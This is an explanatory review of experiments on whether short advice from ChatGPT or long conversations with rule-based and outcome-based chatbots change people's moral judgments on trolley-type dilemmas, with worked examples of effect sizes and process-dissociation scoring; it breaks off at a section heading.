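# Which human moral intuitions give way under AI argument and which hold firm

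## Moral intuitions, and how researchers tell that one has changed

A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right or wrong which comes to mind quickly, without conscious reasoning. Someone who sees a passer-by kick a dog, for example, immediately judges that the kick was wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how far argument can change such judgments. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by having people discuss moral questions with a language model (an AI system that learns from text and can hold a conversation, such as the models behind ChatGPT) and comparing people's views before and after.

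A single conversation can change some moral judgments and leave others unchanged. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. A chatbot then argued with them for five minutes about each of four cases. Where it argued for leniency, participants rated the acts as less immoral afterwards, and still did so two weeks later. The punishment they thought the wrongdoers deserved did not change significantly. The chatbot's instructions covered immorality but not punishment, so the punishment ratings may have held only because the chatbot did not challenge them. Interpreting these results further requires knowing what kinds of moral judgment there are and what counts as a change in one.

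### The kinds of judgment at issue

Many moral intuitions express a *deontological constraint*, a rule against a certain kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, even when the act would have better results. A shop assistant follows such a rule if she refuses to lie to a customer even though the lie would save a colleague's job. A *utilitarian judgment* is a judgment that the act with the best overall results is right, even if it breaks such a rule. A father who breaks a promise to watch his daughter's match so that he can drive a neighbour to hospital may be making one. Psychologists set the two against each other with *sacrificial dilemmas*, imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. In a famous one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

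A *sacred value* (some researchers write "protected value") is one that people refuse to trade for money or other material goods, as when a family will not sell a grandfather's war medals at any price. *Moral conviction* is the extent to which a person experiences an attitude as a question of right and wrong rather than taste or convenience. For example, if one person avoids meat because they dislike the flavour and another because they think killing animals is wrong, only the second person's attitude carries much moral conviction. A *partisan attitude* is a view on a policy or candidate that goes with belonging to a political side, such as a voter's support for a fuel tax that her party campaigns for.

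A *protective norm* is a shared moral rule that shields people from serious harm because most people refuse to break it even when offered reasons to. For example, nursing home staff do not hit residents, however trying a resident may be, and residents are safer because staff do not reconsider this rule on a bad day. *Norm erosion* is a lasting decline in how firmly a population holds such a norm or how often people act on it.

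One issue can fall under several of these terms, as the sale of kidneys does. A woman who hears of a kidney market may recoil at once, which is an intuition. She may believe that nobody should buy body parts however many patients it would save, which is a constraint, and refuse even to discuss a price, which makes it a sacred value for her. Her brother may favour the market because fewer patients would die waiting, which is a utilitarian judgment, and he may hold it with just as much moral conviction. Both views could turn partisan if a political party took up the cause. The ban on sales is also a protective norm for poor people whom a buyer might press to sell. An experiment on kidney sales therefore never tests only one kind of judgment, and when opinions change, researchers need further evidence to tell which part of them changed.

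### Two expectations from before chatbots

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, to defend them. He compared someone justifying a moral view to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They bring up emotional damage, although the story makes clear that there was none. Many end by saying that they cannot explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt and his co-workers used the term *moral dumbfounding* for keeping a moral verdict after the reasons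 given for it have failed.

He also drew on interviews with Americans and Brazilians about acts that offend but harm nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most respondents agreed that nobody got hurt but usually still called the acts wrong. How much watching the acts would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did.

Haidt thought that talk can change moral judgments, though he expected people to change each other's minds more often than their own. A speaker's reasons can work on a listener by setting off a new feeling, such as sympathy for someone the listener had overlooked. People are also drawn towards a view simply because their friends hold it. A person thinking alone may come to a new view by imagining herself in someone else's place, or may override an intuition by logic. Haidt thought that overriding an intuition this way was rare, and likely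 only when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. Even then, she may still feel the old intuition after her stated judgment has changed. He offered this account as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as established fact. If it holds for chatbots, weak intuitions should move, strongly felt ones should mostly hold, and the logical quality of the argument should matter little.

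The dumbfounding evidence is open to dispute, and *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* critically re-examines it. One difficulty is that people may not believe the story's assurances. A reader who thinks the siblings took a serious risk has a reason to condemn them, even after an interviewer points out that things turned out well.

Other psychologists gave reflection a larger role in moral judgment. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, had people take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short sums with tempting wrong answers, before they judged moral dilemmas. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. Taking the test first led to more utilitarian answers. Their other experiment used Haidt's example of consensual incest between adult siblings. Participants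 read the story with either a strong or a weak argument that the act was acceptable, and only some were given time to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had time to think, which suggests that reasons can influence moral judgments.

Later attempts to repeat these results have mostly failed. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts, both unsuccessful. In one, people who saw the reflection puzzles first gave no more utilitarian answers than others. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* (Herec and colleagues, 2022) repeated the incest experiment with Czech students, using plans fixed in advance and far larger samples than the original. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made a difference.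 Among 717, the stronger argument did very slightly better, and its advantage was the same with or without time to think. The evidence still suggests that good arguments have a faint effect, but it no longer supports the idea that this effect depends on a pause for thought.

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, tested whether reasons change people's decisions on a wider range of dilemmas. Participants chose one of two options, read reasons for the option they had picked, for the one they had rejected, or for both, and then chose again. Those who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Participants were more likely to keep their initial choice than to switch, whichever reasons they read, and that choice predicted their final one far better than the reasons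 did. This was partly because they rated the reasons for their own side more highly. Ahmadi used a similar procedure in a Persian-language paper on the same question and also found that few people changed their decision.

Thinking about reasons may still affect moral judgments. If reasons are afterthoughts, dwelling on them should hardly change a person's verdict. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* spells out and tests this prediction. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2025), who reported on its findings, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, while their sensitivity to consequences stayed the same. In that study, reflection had an effect, but it did not lead people towards utilitarian answers.

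The older research may not predict how chatbots affect moral intuitions, though. A participant who reads a prewritten argument cannot raise objections to it, and the argument won't persuade her if it doesn't address her actual worry. A chatbot can ask what her worry is and respond to it.

### Measuring a change

In the usual experiment, people rate an act, encounter an argument, and rate the same act again. In an invented example, 100 people rate the manager who promotes his relative on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The researcher randomly assigns 50 of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for leniency. The other 50, the *control group*, talk with a chatbot about pets. Both groups then rate him again. The average ratings are as follows.

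| Group | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for leniency | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Talk about pets (control) | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The first group's ratings fell by 0.8 points, but the control group's fell by 0.2 without any argument, so the argument accounts for only 0.6 points of the drop. To compare this with results on other scales, researchers convert it to an *effect size*, written *d*, by dividing the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, *d* is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Two weeks later, the difference between the groups was 0.3 points, so half of the effect had gone.

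A large *d* doesn't always mean that people changed their minds much. To calculate *d*, the average change is divided by the spread of the ratings, which is small when ratings start close together. Studies that measure the same people twice sometimes divide by the spread of the individual changes instead, which can be smaller still. In Teng and colleagues' study, participants lowered their ratings by about half a point after arguments for leniency, for a reported *d* of at least 0.83. Their average rating afterwards was still about 7 out of 9, so they still thought the acts were wrong, though somewhat less so than before.

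Researchers who care about verdicts often count the people on each side of the scale's midpoint instead of averaging their ratings. If 80% of the first group placed the promotion above the midpoint before the talk and 72% did so after, the share fell by 8 *percentage points* (10% of the original 80%). This measure picks up people who change sides but misses anyone who moves from 9 to 6. Such moves can lower the average by half a point even if nobody changes sides.

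### Changes that argument did not cause

People's moral ratings change even when nobody tries to persuade them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas and the same six again about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, by almost two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint to the opposite verdict. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. When 241 of the participants came back for a third round, few attributed the changes to thinking or talking with others, and those who did accounted for only about 17% of the shifts between the first two rounds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some of the movement may be measurement error, with people's real views steadier than their answers. Either way, if a chatbot experiment without a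 control group found 14% of verdicts reversed after a week, that would not show that the chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

This wandering becomes treacherous when researchers pick people out by their first answer. Any one rating reflects a settled view plus the luck of the moment, such as mood or a hasty reading. Among those who gave a very high rating, luck will more often have pushed upwards, and next time it will not do so again to the same degree. Their average drops towards that of the whole group. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If ratings spread equally widely on both occasions, its expected size follows from a simple formula:

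expected second rating = *m* + *r* × (first rating − *m*)

Here *m* is the average of the whole group and *r* is the correlation between the two rounds, which is 1 when people keep their places exactly and 0 when the first round has no bearing on the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average *r* of 0.66. Borrow that value for a nine-point scale on which the whole group averages 5.5. People who first answered 7.5 should then average 5.5 + 0.66 × 2, or about 6.8, the second time. They have come down by 0.7 points and nobody has argued with them. People who first answered 3.5 will have gone up by the same amount. (Over a few minutes people remember their answers, so *r* is probably higher and the drift smaller.)

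A chatbot that argues high raters down and low raters up would therefore seem to succeed even if its arguments had no effect. Teng and colleagues' chatbot did this, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. They report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The main comparison cannot rule it out, because it pooled high and low control ratings, which averaged near the middle of the scale, so their upward and downward drifts largely cancelled. A safer design would choose the direction of argument at random, or compare people with others who started from equally extreme ratings and heard no argument.

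Participants may also try to please the experimenter, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. If people rate an act, hear five minutes of argument that their rating is too high, and then rate the act again, they can guess what the researcher hopes for. A control chat about pets contains no such hint, so comparing the two groups cannot rule out a demand effect. Privacy helps somewhat. The experimenter in Hong Kong did not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and made sure that participants knew it. A delay helps too. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, repeated their test two weeks after the conversations to separate real change from compliance. They scored it by process dissociation, a method that uses paired dilemmas to estimate separately how much a person responds to rules against harm and to overall results. A delay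 alone cannot rule out a demand effect, because the same people are answering the same questions for the same researchers, and some will remember which answer the chatbot favoured.

Asking people whether they were swayed is not a reliable way to tell whether they were. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice with 767 participants, according to bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital technology. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants denied that the advice had influenced their answers. But the answers they said they would have given without the advice still leaned towards the side it had taken.

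A change that passes all these checks may still have little to do with argument. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which openly uses reason, evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. A third possibility is *deference*, or adopting a judgment because an adviser gave it and not because of the reasons offered. To distinguish deference from persuasion by reasons, an experiment needs a group that hears the recommendation alone. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) included such a group in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They found that in everyday dilemmas between self-interest and altruism, a language model's advice moved people no more with good reasons than with none, though patently absurd reasons may have weakened its effect.

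## Short advice on whether to kill one person to save several

The simplest way to test whether a language model can change a moral judgment is to show people a few sentences of its advice on a dilemma and then ask for their verdict. Most experiments of this kind use two cases based on work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the *switch case*, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge case*, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five, yet most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

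The two cases test different rules. A rule against killing anyone forbids both acts, while a narrower rule against using a person as a means of saving others forbids only the push. The stranger's body stops the trolley, whereas pulling the lever would work just as well if the side track were empty. Someone who would pull the lever but not push is therefore consistent, and advice that gets her to approve of the push has changed her view on the rule that people usually hold more firmly.

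### ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge case

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran the first experiment on its moral advice, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. They asked ChatGPT several times, in varying words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They kept three answers on each side. Each participant saw one of these answers with either the switch case or the footbridge case. Some were told that ChatGPT had written the answer, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

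Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards correctly identify their adviser and the advice. In the footbridge case, 63% of participants approved of the push when ChatGPT recommended it, and 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the same text was attributed to a "moral adviser", the figures were 72% and 17%. With either adviser, the majority verdict changed with the advice. The advice also shifted verdicts in the switch case. Most participants denied that the advice had influenced them. Participants thought other people were easier to sway, and only 67% believed that the other participants would have judged the same without it.

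To test whether ChatGPT's reasons had persuaded people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the footbridge case with 1,269 people, again counting only those who remembered the advice and its source. They reused one earlier answer in favor of pushing the stranger and one against. Half of the versions kept the argument, and the other half gave only the recommendation. The table shows the percentage of participants who said that pushing the stranger was right.

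| Named source | Told to push, with reasons | Told to push, no reasons | Told not to push, with reasons | Told not to push, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

Including an argument with the advice had no detectable effect on whether participants followed it, although they found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6, when ChatGPT was the source). They thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser, but its advice influenced them about as much.

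Among the people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the same text as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT group took the advice first and then, unable to appeal to a chatbot's moral authority, justified doing so by telling themselves that its argument was good. This is the kind of after-the-fact reasoning that Haidt described, applied to a judgment they had taken from the chatbot.

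Reasons do matter in some settings. *Moral conformity in online interactions* (Kelly, Ngo and colleagues, 2017) found that other people's moral opinions had more influence online when they came with rational justifications. Those opinions were from peers, though, and people may scrutinise a peer's reasons more than an adviser's.

### The missing comparison

Neither of these experiments included a group that received no advice, so the gap between 70% and 27% could come from advice to push, advice not to push, or both. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, pointed out this problem and surveyed 111 people in Japan without giving them advice. Of these, 22.5% approved of the push and 50.5% approved of pulling the lever. Another 1,814 people read advice on one of four questions, two of which had nothing to do with trolleys. The language model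 GPT-4 wrote all of the advice, and Ikeda attributed it to either ChatGPT or an expert. In the switch case, verdicts moved towards the advice, whether it was for or against pulling the lever. The advice had no detectable effect in the footbridge case.

If American approval of pushing started near the Japanese 22.5%, advice not to push barely changed it in the US experiments, while advice to push roughly tripled it. It may well have started higher. But Krügel and colleagues cite surveys in which most people reject the push, so a few sentences of advice to push very probably raised approval from a minority to a majority.

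It is unclear why the same kind of advice failed in Japan. Ikeda had about 113 people in each condition, which is too few to detect a small effect but enough to detect one as large as in the American experiments. Those experiments dropped everyone who could not recall the advice, which was 59% of the sample in 2023. The people who remained had read it attentively, and some may have remembered it because it had impressed them. Ikeda describes no such filter. The filter cannot be the whole explanation, because the Japanese participants did respond to advice on the switch case. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not work against a judgment that rests on strong negative feelings, perhaps especially in Japan. That would fit Haidt's account, but then the American results would need another explanation.

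### Advice to keep the rule and advice to break it

A German dissertation reached nearly the opposite result from the American experiments. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) gave 1,168 people, most of them students at the University of Regensburg, nine dilemmas adapted from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his co-workers. Three were high-conflict moral dilemmas, such as one set on a lifeboat, three were moral dilemmas with less conflict, and three were everyday choices with no moral content, such as taking the train or the bus. Wolff dropped one everyday choice because more than 90% of participants gave the same answer.

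Before each decision, participants read two or three sentences that recommended an option and explained why. Wolff drafted these with ChatGPT and presented them as coming either from ChatGPT or from a human moral expert. For each dilemma, the advice randomly favoured either the rule or the better overall result. A control group received no advice.

Advice to respect the rule changed people's choices, but advice to go by results had no detectable effect. Wolff reports the effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of a choice are the chance that someone makes it divided by the chance that she does not, and a ratio of 1 means that advice left the odds unchanged. Advice for the rule multiplied the odds of a rule-respecting choice by 1.75 when it came from the AI and by 1.78 when it came from the human expert. For advice that favoured results, the ratios were 0.98 for the AI and 1.09 for the expert,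 neither distinguishable from 1. In Wolff's statistical model, a typical participant facing a typical dilemma has a 42% chance of choosing the rule without advice, which rises to 56% if the AI recommends the rule and stays at 42% if it recommends the opposite. Even the effective advice had a modest influence, since the advice conditions together explained only about 2% of the variation in people's choices.

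Another of Wolff's findings seems to contradict this. Participants followed both kinds of advice equally often, slightly more than half the time. But about 58% of choices would have gone by results without any advice, so people could often agree with advice to go by results without being influenced by it. How often people follow advice is a poor measure of its influence unless a control group shows what they would have chosen alone.

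In the dissertation's fourth study, participants made a decision, read advice and then decided again. Advice against their first choice made them less likely to stick to it. In sacrificial dilemmas, this effect was stronger for people who had first chosen the utilitarian option than for those who had refused the sacrifice. Another study tested whether people trust a machine or a human more when the two disagree. Participants relied on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, regardless of which adviser gave it. When both advisers agreed, participants mostly followed their advice. In the remaining study, which used twenty everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, advice swayed participants toward either choice, so the imbalance found in sacrificial dilemmas does not extend to moral advice in general.

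Research on majority opinion had found a similar imbalance before chatbots. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, gave people trolley-type dilemmas with invented percentages showing how earlier participants had answered, but no arguments. People conformed when the majority had kept to the rule but not when it had chosen the better result.

A person's own reaction to a case can have the same effect. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, took people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle and showed them one dilemma in which nearly everyone refuses to do what the principle demands. (In a well-known dilemma of this type, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and using his organs.) Afterwards participants believed in the principle less, and the change persisted. The experiment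 shows that one well-chosen example can change a moral belief, but the belief that changed was an abstract principle, and an intuition changed it. The experiment does not show that an example can dislodge an intuition.

The imbalance may partly depend on how researchers ask the question. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, reproduced Bostyn and Roets's result with 242 people. They then had another 483 people judge each dilemma twice, before and after seeing the invented figures. This time both kinds of majority influenced the final judgments. They reported this in the abstract of a conference talk that they later withdrew, so it deserves limited weight, but it suggests that researchers who record only the final answer can miss shifts towards accepting the sacrifice.

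### Why advice might work better in one direction

One possible explanation is that people distrust advisers who recommend killing. Myers and Everett (2025) tested this in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, in which 1,008 people in the UK saw human or AI advisers judge two kinds of dilemma. In the first kind, the death was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find people hiding in a cellar. In the second, it was a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Participants trusted advisers who recommended the sacrifice less than those who opposed it in the first kind of dilemma, but more in the second. This was largely because participants trusted advisers who agreed with them. Once Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, participants trusted advisers who opposed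 the sacrifice more than those who recommended it in both kinds.

But low trust does not necessarily stop people from following advice. Myers and Everett also found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, yet Wolff and Krügel and colleagues found that advice from either source had about the same influence. The American participants readily followed advice to push the stranger, even though such advice should arouse the most distrust. Distrust also depends on how the adviser sounds. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants facing grave dilemmas attributed more moral agency to a chatbot that sounded competent, particularly when it recommended the sacrifice.

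A second possibility is a *ceiling effect*, in which so many people already choose an option that advice can persuade few others. In Wolff's control group, 74% chose the utilitarian option in the lifeboat case and 76% did so in another high-conflict case, so advice to choose it could not have raised those shares much. But only 39% chose it in the third high-conflict case. If advice had worked where more people could be persuaded, the average across cases should have shown some effect, and it showed none. A ceiling also cannot explain Ikeda's result, because 77.5% of the Japanese control group rejected the push, leaving many people whom advice to push could have persuaded. It may explain why advice *against* pushing seems to have had so little effect in the United States.

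Wolff suggests that giving reasons may have backfired, because explaining why one person should die draws attention to that death. A bare recommendation might have met less resistance. In the 2025 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, approval of the push was slightly lower when the advice came with reasons, as Wolff's account predicts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Advice with reasons still persuaded at least 70% of participants to approve of the push.

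Krügel and colleagues have a different explanation for why people follow advice at all. Choosing between the bad options in a dilemma is unpleasant, and advice of any kind offers an easy way out. This would explain why neither the reasons nor the source mattered in their experiment. But if people were looking for relief, they should follow advice more often when the choice is harder, and Wolff's participants followed it about as often on non-moral choices as on the high-conflict dilemmas. People looking for relief should also welcome advice in either direction, yet Wolff's participants ignored the advice to go by results.

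Wolff also asked participants how easy each decision felt. Across all the dilemmas, advice made no difference. For the hardest ones, the dissertation's results section reports that advice made decisions feel less easy, but its discussion section says advice made them feel easier. The evidence that advice brings relief is therefore weak.

Concern for appearances fits the imbalance better. Bostyn and Roets proposed that people don't want to look like someone who would trade one life for others. People have some reason to worry about this, since Myers and Everett review studies in which participants trusted others less for endorsing such sacrifices. A majority that favors the rule, or an adviser who recommends it, gives a hesitant person support for the more respectable answer, but support for the sacrifice doesn't protect her reputation. This account doesn't easily explain the American footbridge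 results either, unless an adviser's approval can sometimes make the push look respectable.

Differences between people may also contribute. *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity* (Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory) found that people with utilitarian leanings conformed to a group's moral ratings more than people with rule-based leanings. Likewise, in Wolff's fourth study, the people who had chosen the sacrifice were the easiest to sway. Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022) questions whether this is conformity, since utilitarians may converge because their theory gives them a more definite method for reaching an answer, just as people who do a sum converge more than people who guess.

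None of these explanations accounts for all of the results. The best-supported finding is that short advice has about the same influence whether people think it comes from a chatbot or a human. Experiments differ on whether advice moves people more easily towards the rule or away from it. The American footbridge results are the clearest evidence that a constraint can give way, but Ikeda tried to extend them and found no effect on the footbridge case.

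### From a single message to a conversation

The advice in these experiments was a prewritten text of a few sentences, so participants could not raise objections as they could in a conversation. Wolff's finding that advice to judge by results had no effect shows only that two or three sentences were not enough. Sustained argument might work better. But if people follow short advice because it spares them from thinking, a longer discussion that makes them think could be less effective.

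The American experiments also did not record participants' judgments before the advice. A participant who had no opinion and adopted the first one offered therefore looks the same in the data as one who gave up a firm conviction, though only the second would show that a constraint had given way. Wolff's fourth study partly separates these cases, because participants had already committed to an answer. But its forced choice did not measure how strongly they held that answer, and a person can switch between two options without feeling strongly about either.

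Researchers also chose which side the advice would take, so the results do not show which way ordinary chatbot use would sway people. Krügel and colleagues note that by 2023 ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side on it. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that language models tend to favour inaction in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" more often than "yes". In the footbridge dilemma, both tendencies favour not pushing the stranger.

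Participants in the American and Japanese experiments gave their verdicts immediately after reading the advice, with no follow-up days later. Someone who adopts an answer to get past an awkward question may no longer hold it the next morning. Lyu and colleagues could check whether the change had lasted because they tested people again two weeks after their conversations with a chatbot.

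## Long conversations with a rule-based or an outcome-based chatbot

Lyu and colleagues used a long series of conversations instead of a few sentences of advice. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and gave one deontological principles and the other utilitarian ones. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and, after each discussion, decided alone whether the harmful act was appropriate.

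In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas three times: alone, then with a randomly assigned chatbot a week later, then alone again two weeks after that. They had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, about 49 per person but only two or three per dilemma. In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based chatbot or a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot.

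### Scoring rules and results separately

If a conversation leads someone to approve more often of sacrificing one person to save others, she may have come to care more about the people saved or less about the person harmed, and counting her approvals cannot show which. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, use psychopathy to illustrate this problem. People with strong psychopathic traits approve of more sacrifices than others do, probably because harming someone bothers them less rather than because they care more about everyone's welfare.

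*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) separates the two using process dissociation, a method borrowed from memory research. Its dilemmas come in pairs. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one pair in which a driver can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving into someone else. In the *incongruent* version, the driver would hit an old woman, so the rule against harming people favours staying on course, but the overall result favours swerving. In the *congruent* version, the driver would hit a group of children, so both favour staying on course.

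The method assumes that results settle a person's verdict with probability *U*, her utilitarian inclination. When they do, she rejects the harm in congruent dilemmas and accepts it in incongruent ones. When they do not, the rule against harm settles the verdict with probability *D*, her deontological inclination, and she rejects the harm in both versions. If neither settles it, she accepts the harm. She therefore rejects harm with probability *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D* in congruent dilemmas and (1 − *U*) × *D* in incongruent ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *U*, and *D* follows:

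*U* = P(reject harm in congruent dilemmas) − P(reject harm in incongruent dilemmas)

*D* = P(reject harm in incongruent dilemmas) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 85% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and her *D* is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. After talking to a chatbot, she rejects it in 90% and 40%. Her *U* is now 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.5, but her *D*, the measure of her constraint, is still 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Yet she now approves of 60% of the sacrifices that would save more people, up from 40%.

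For comparison, 1,010 people judged nine of the pairs in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, 2020). They rejected the harm in 76% of congruent dilemmas and 43% of incongruent ones. Those averages give a *U* of about 0.33 and a *D* of about 0.64.

Some evidence suggests that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that occupying people with another mental task lowered only *U*, while encouraging empathy raised only *D*.

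### What the two chatbots changed

The table shows the average scores in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment. They standardised the scores, so 0 is the average over all participants and rounds, and 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
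| Outcome-based | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The rule-based chatbot raised people's deontological inclination and the outcome-based chatbot raised their utilitarian inclination, each by a little over 0.8 standard deviations. Neither had a statistically detectable effect on the other inclination. These conversations moved people about equally far in either direction, whereas Wolff's two or three sentences of advice had moved them only towards the rule. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and *d* = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 in deontological inclination and 0.73 in utilitarian inclination.

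People kept 72% of the deontological gain and 81% of the utilitarian gain, measured from their own starting points. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the deontological gain fades somewhat while the utilitarian gain is stable, because only the deontological drop was statistically significant. But the drops were 0.23 and 0.16, and with about 60 people in each group, that difference is too small to show that one kind of change lasts longer.

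The second experiment compared both chatbots with the control group. The outcome-based chatbot again raised utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67) and had no detectable effect on deontological inclination (*d* = −0.10). The rule-based chatbot raised deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77), and this time it also clearly lowered utilitarian inclination (*d* = −0.75). The second experiment had no follow-up, so only the first provides evidence that the changes last.

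### A constraint outweighed or a constraint weakened

People who talked to the outcome-based chatbot changed in the same way as the woman in the worked example, whose constraint was *outweighed*. If it had been *weakened* instead, *D* would have fallen. The next table compares the two kinds of change, using invented rates that produce the same approval of sacrifices in both cases.

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
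|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Constraint outweighed | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Constraint weakened | 65% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The difference between a weakened constraint and an outweighed one shows up in congruent dilemmas, where the harm achieves too little to justify it. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a congruent version of the crying-baby case, in which smothering the baby would save the townspeople only from forced labour. A woman whose constraint had weakened would approve of harm in more cases like this, while a woman whose constraint had been outweighed would approve of it in fewer, because she had become more discriminating about when harm is worth it.

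That matters little to the person on the footbridge, though, because both women now approve of 60% of the sacrifices that save more lives. *D* measures how often the rule decides the cases that results do not, and results now decide half of the outweighed woman's cases instead of a quarter. She therefore obeys the rule less often than before, even though her *D* is the same. So Lyu and colleagues' finding is compatible with people obeying the rule much less often. Their averages do not show how many more sacrifices people approved of, because they report standardised scores.

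The evidence that the constraint stayed intact is also weaker than it looks. Kunnari and colleagues point out that *D* is calculated from *U*, so a high *U* pushes *D* towards its extremes. With ten dilemmas of each kind, for example, a *U* of 0.9 can arise in only two ways. Someone who rejects the harm in all ten congruent dilemmas and one incongruent one has a *D* of 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. Someone who rejects it in nine congruent dilemmas and no incongruent ones has a *D* of 0. *D* is therefore least informative about the people whom the outcome-based chatbot influenced most.

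The spread of the scores fits this worry. Among people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot, the standard deviation of deontological inclination rose from 0.77 to 1.14, while the average hardly changed. In the second experiment, it was 1.20, compared with 0.81 in the control group. The formula may have produced the extra spread, or some people's constraints may have weakened while others' strengthened, leaving the average about the same.

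The formula also fails for anyone who gives the utilitarian answer every time, because *U* is then 1 and calculating *D* requires dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues dropped five such people across the two experiments. That is too few to change the averages much, but these people's answers showed no sign of the constraint.

### Persuasion or borrowed verdicts

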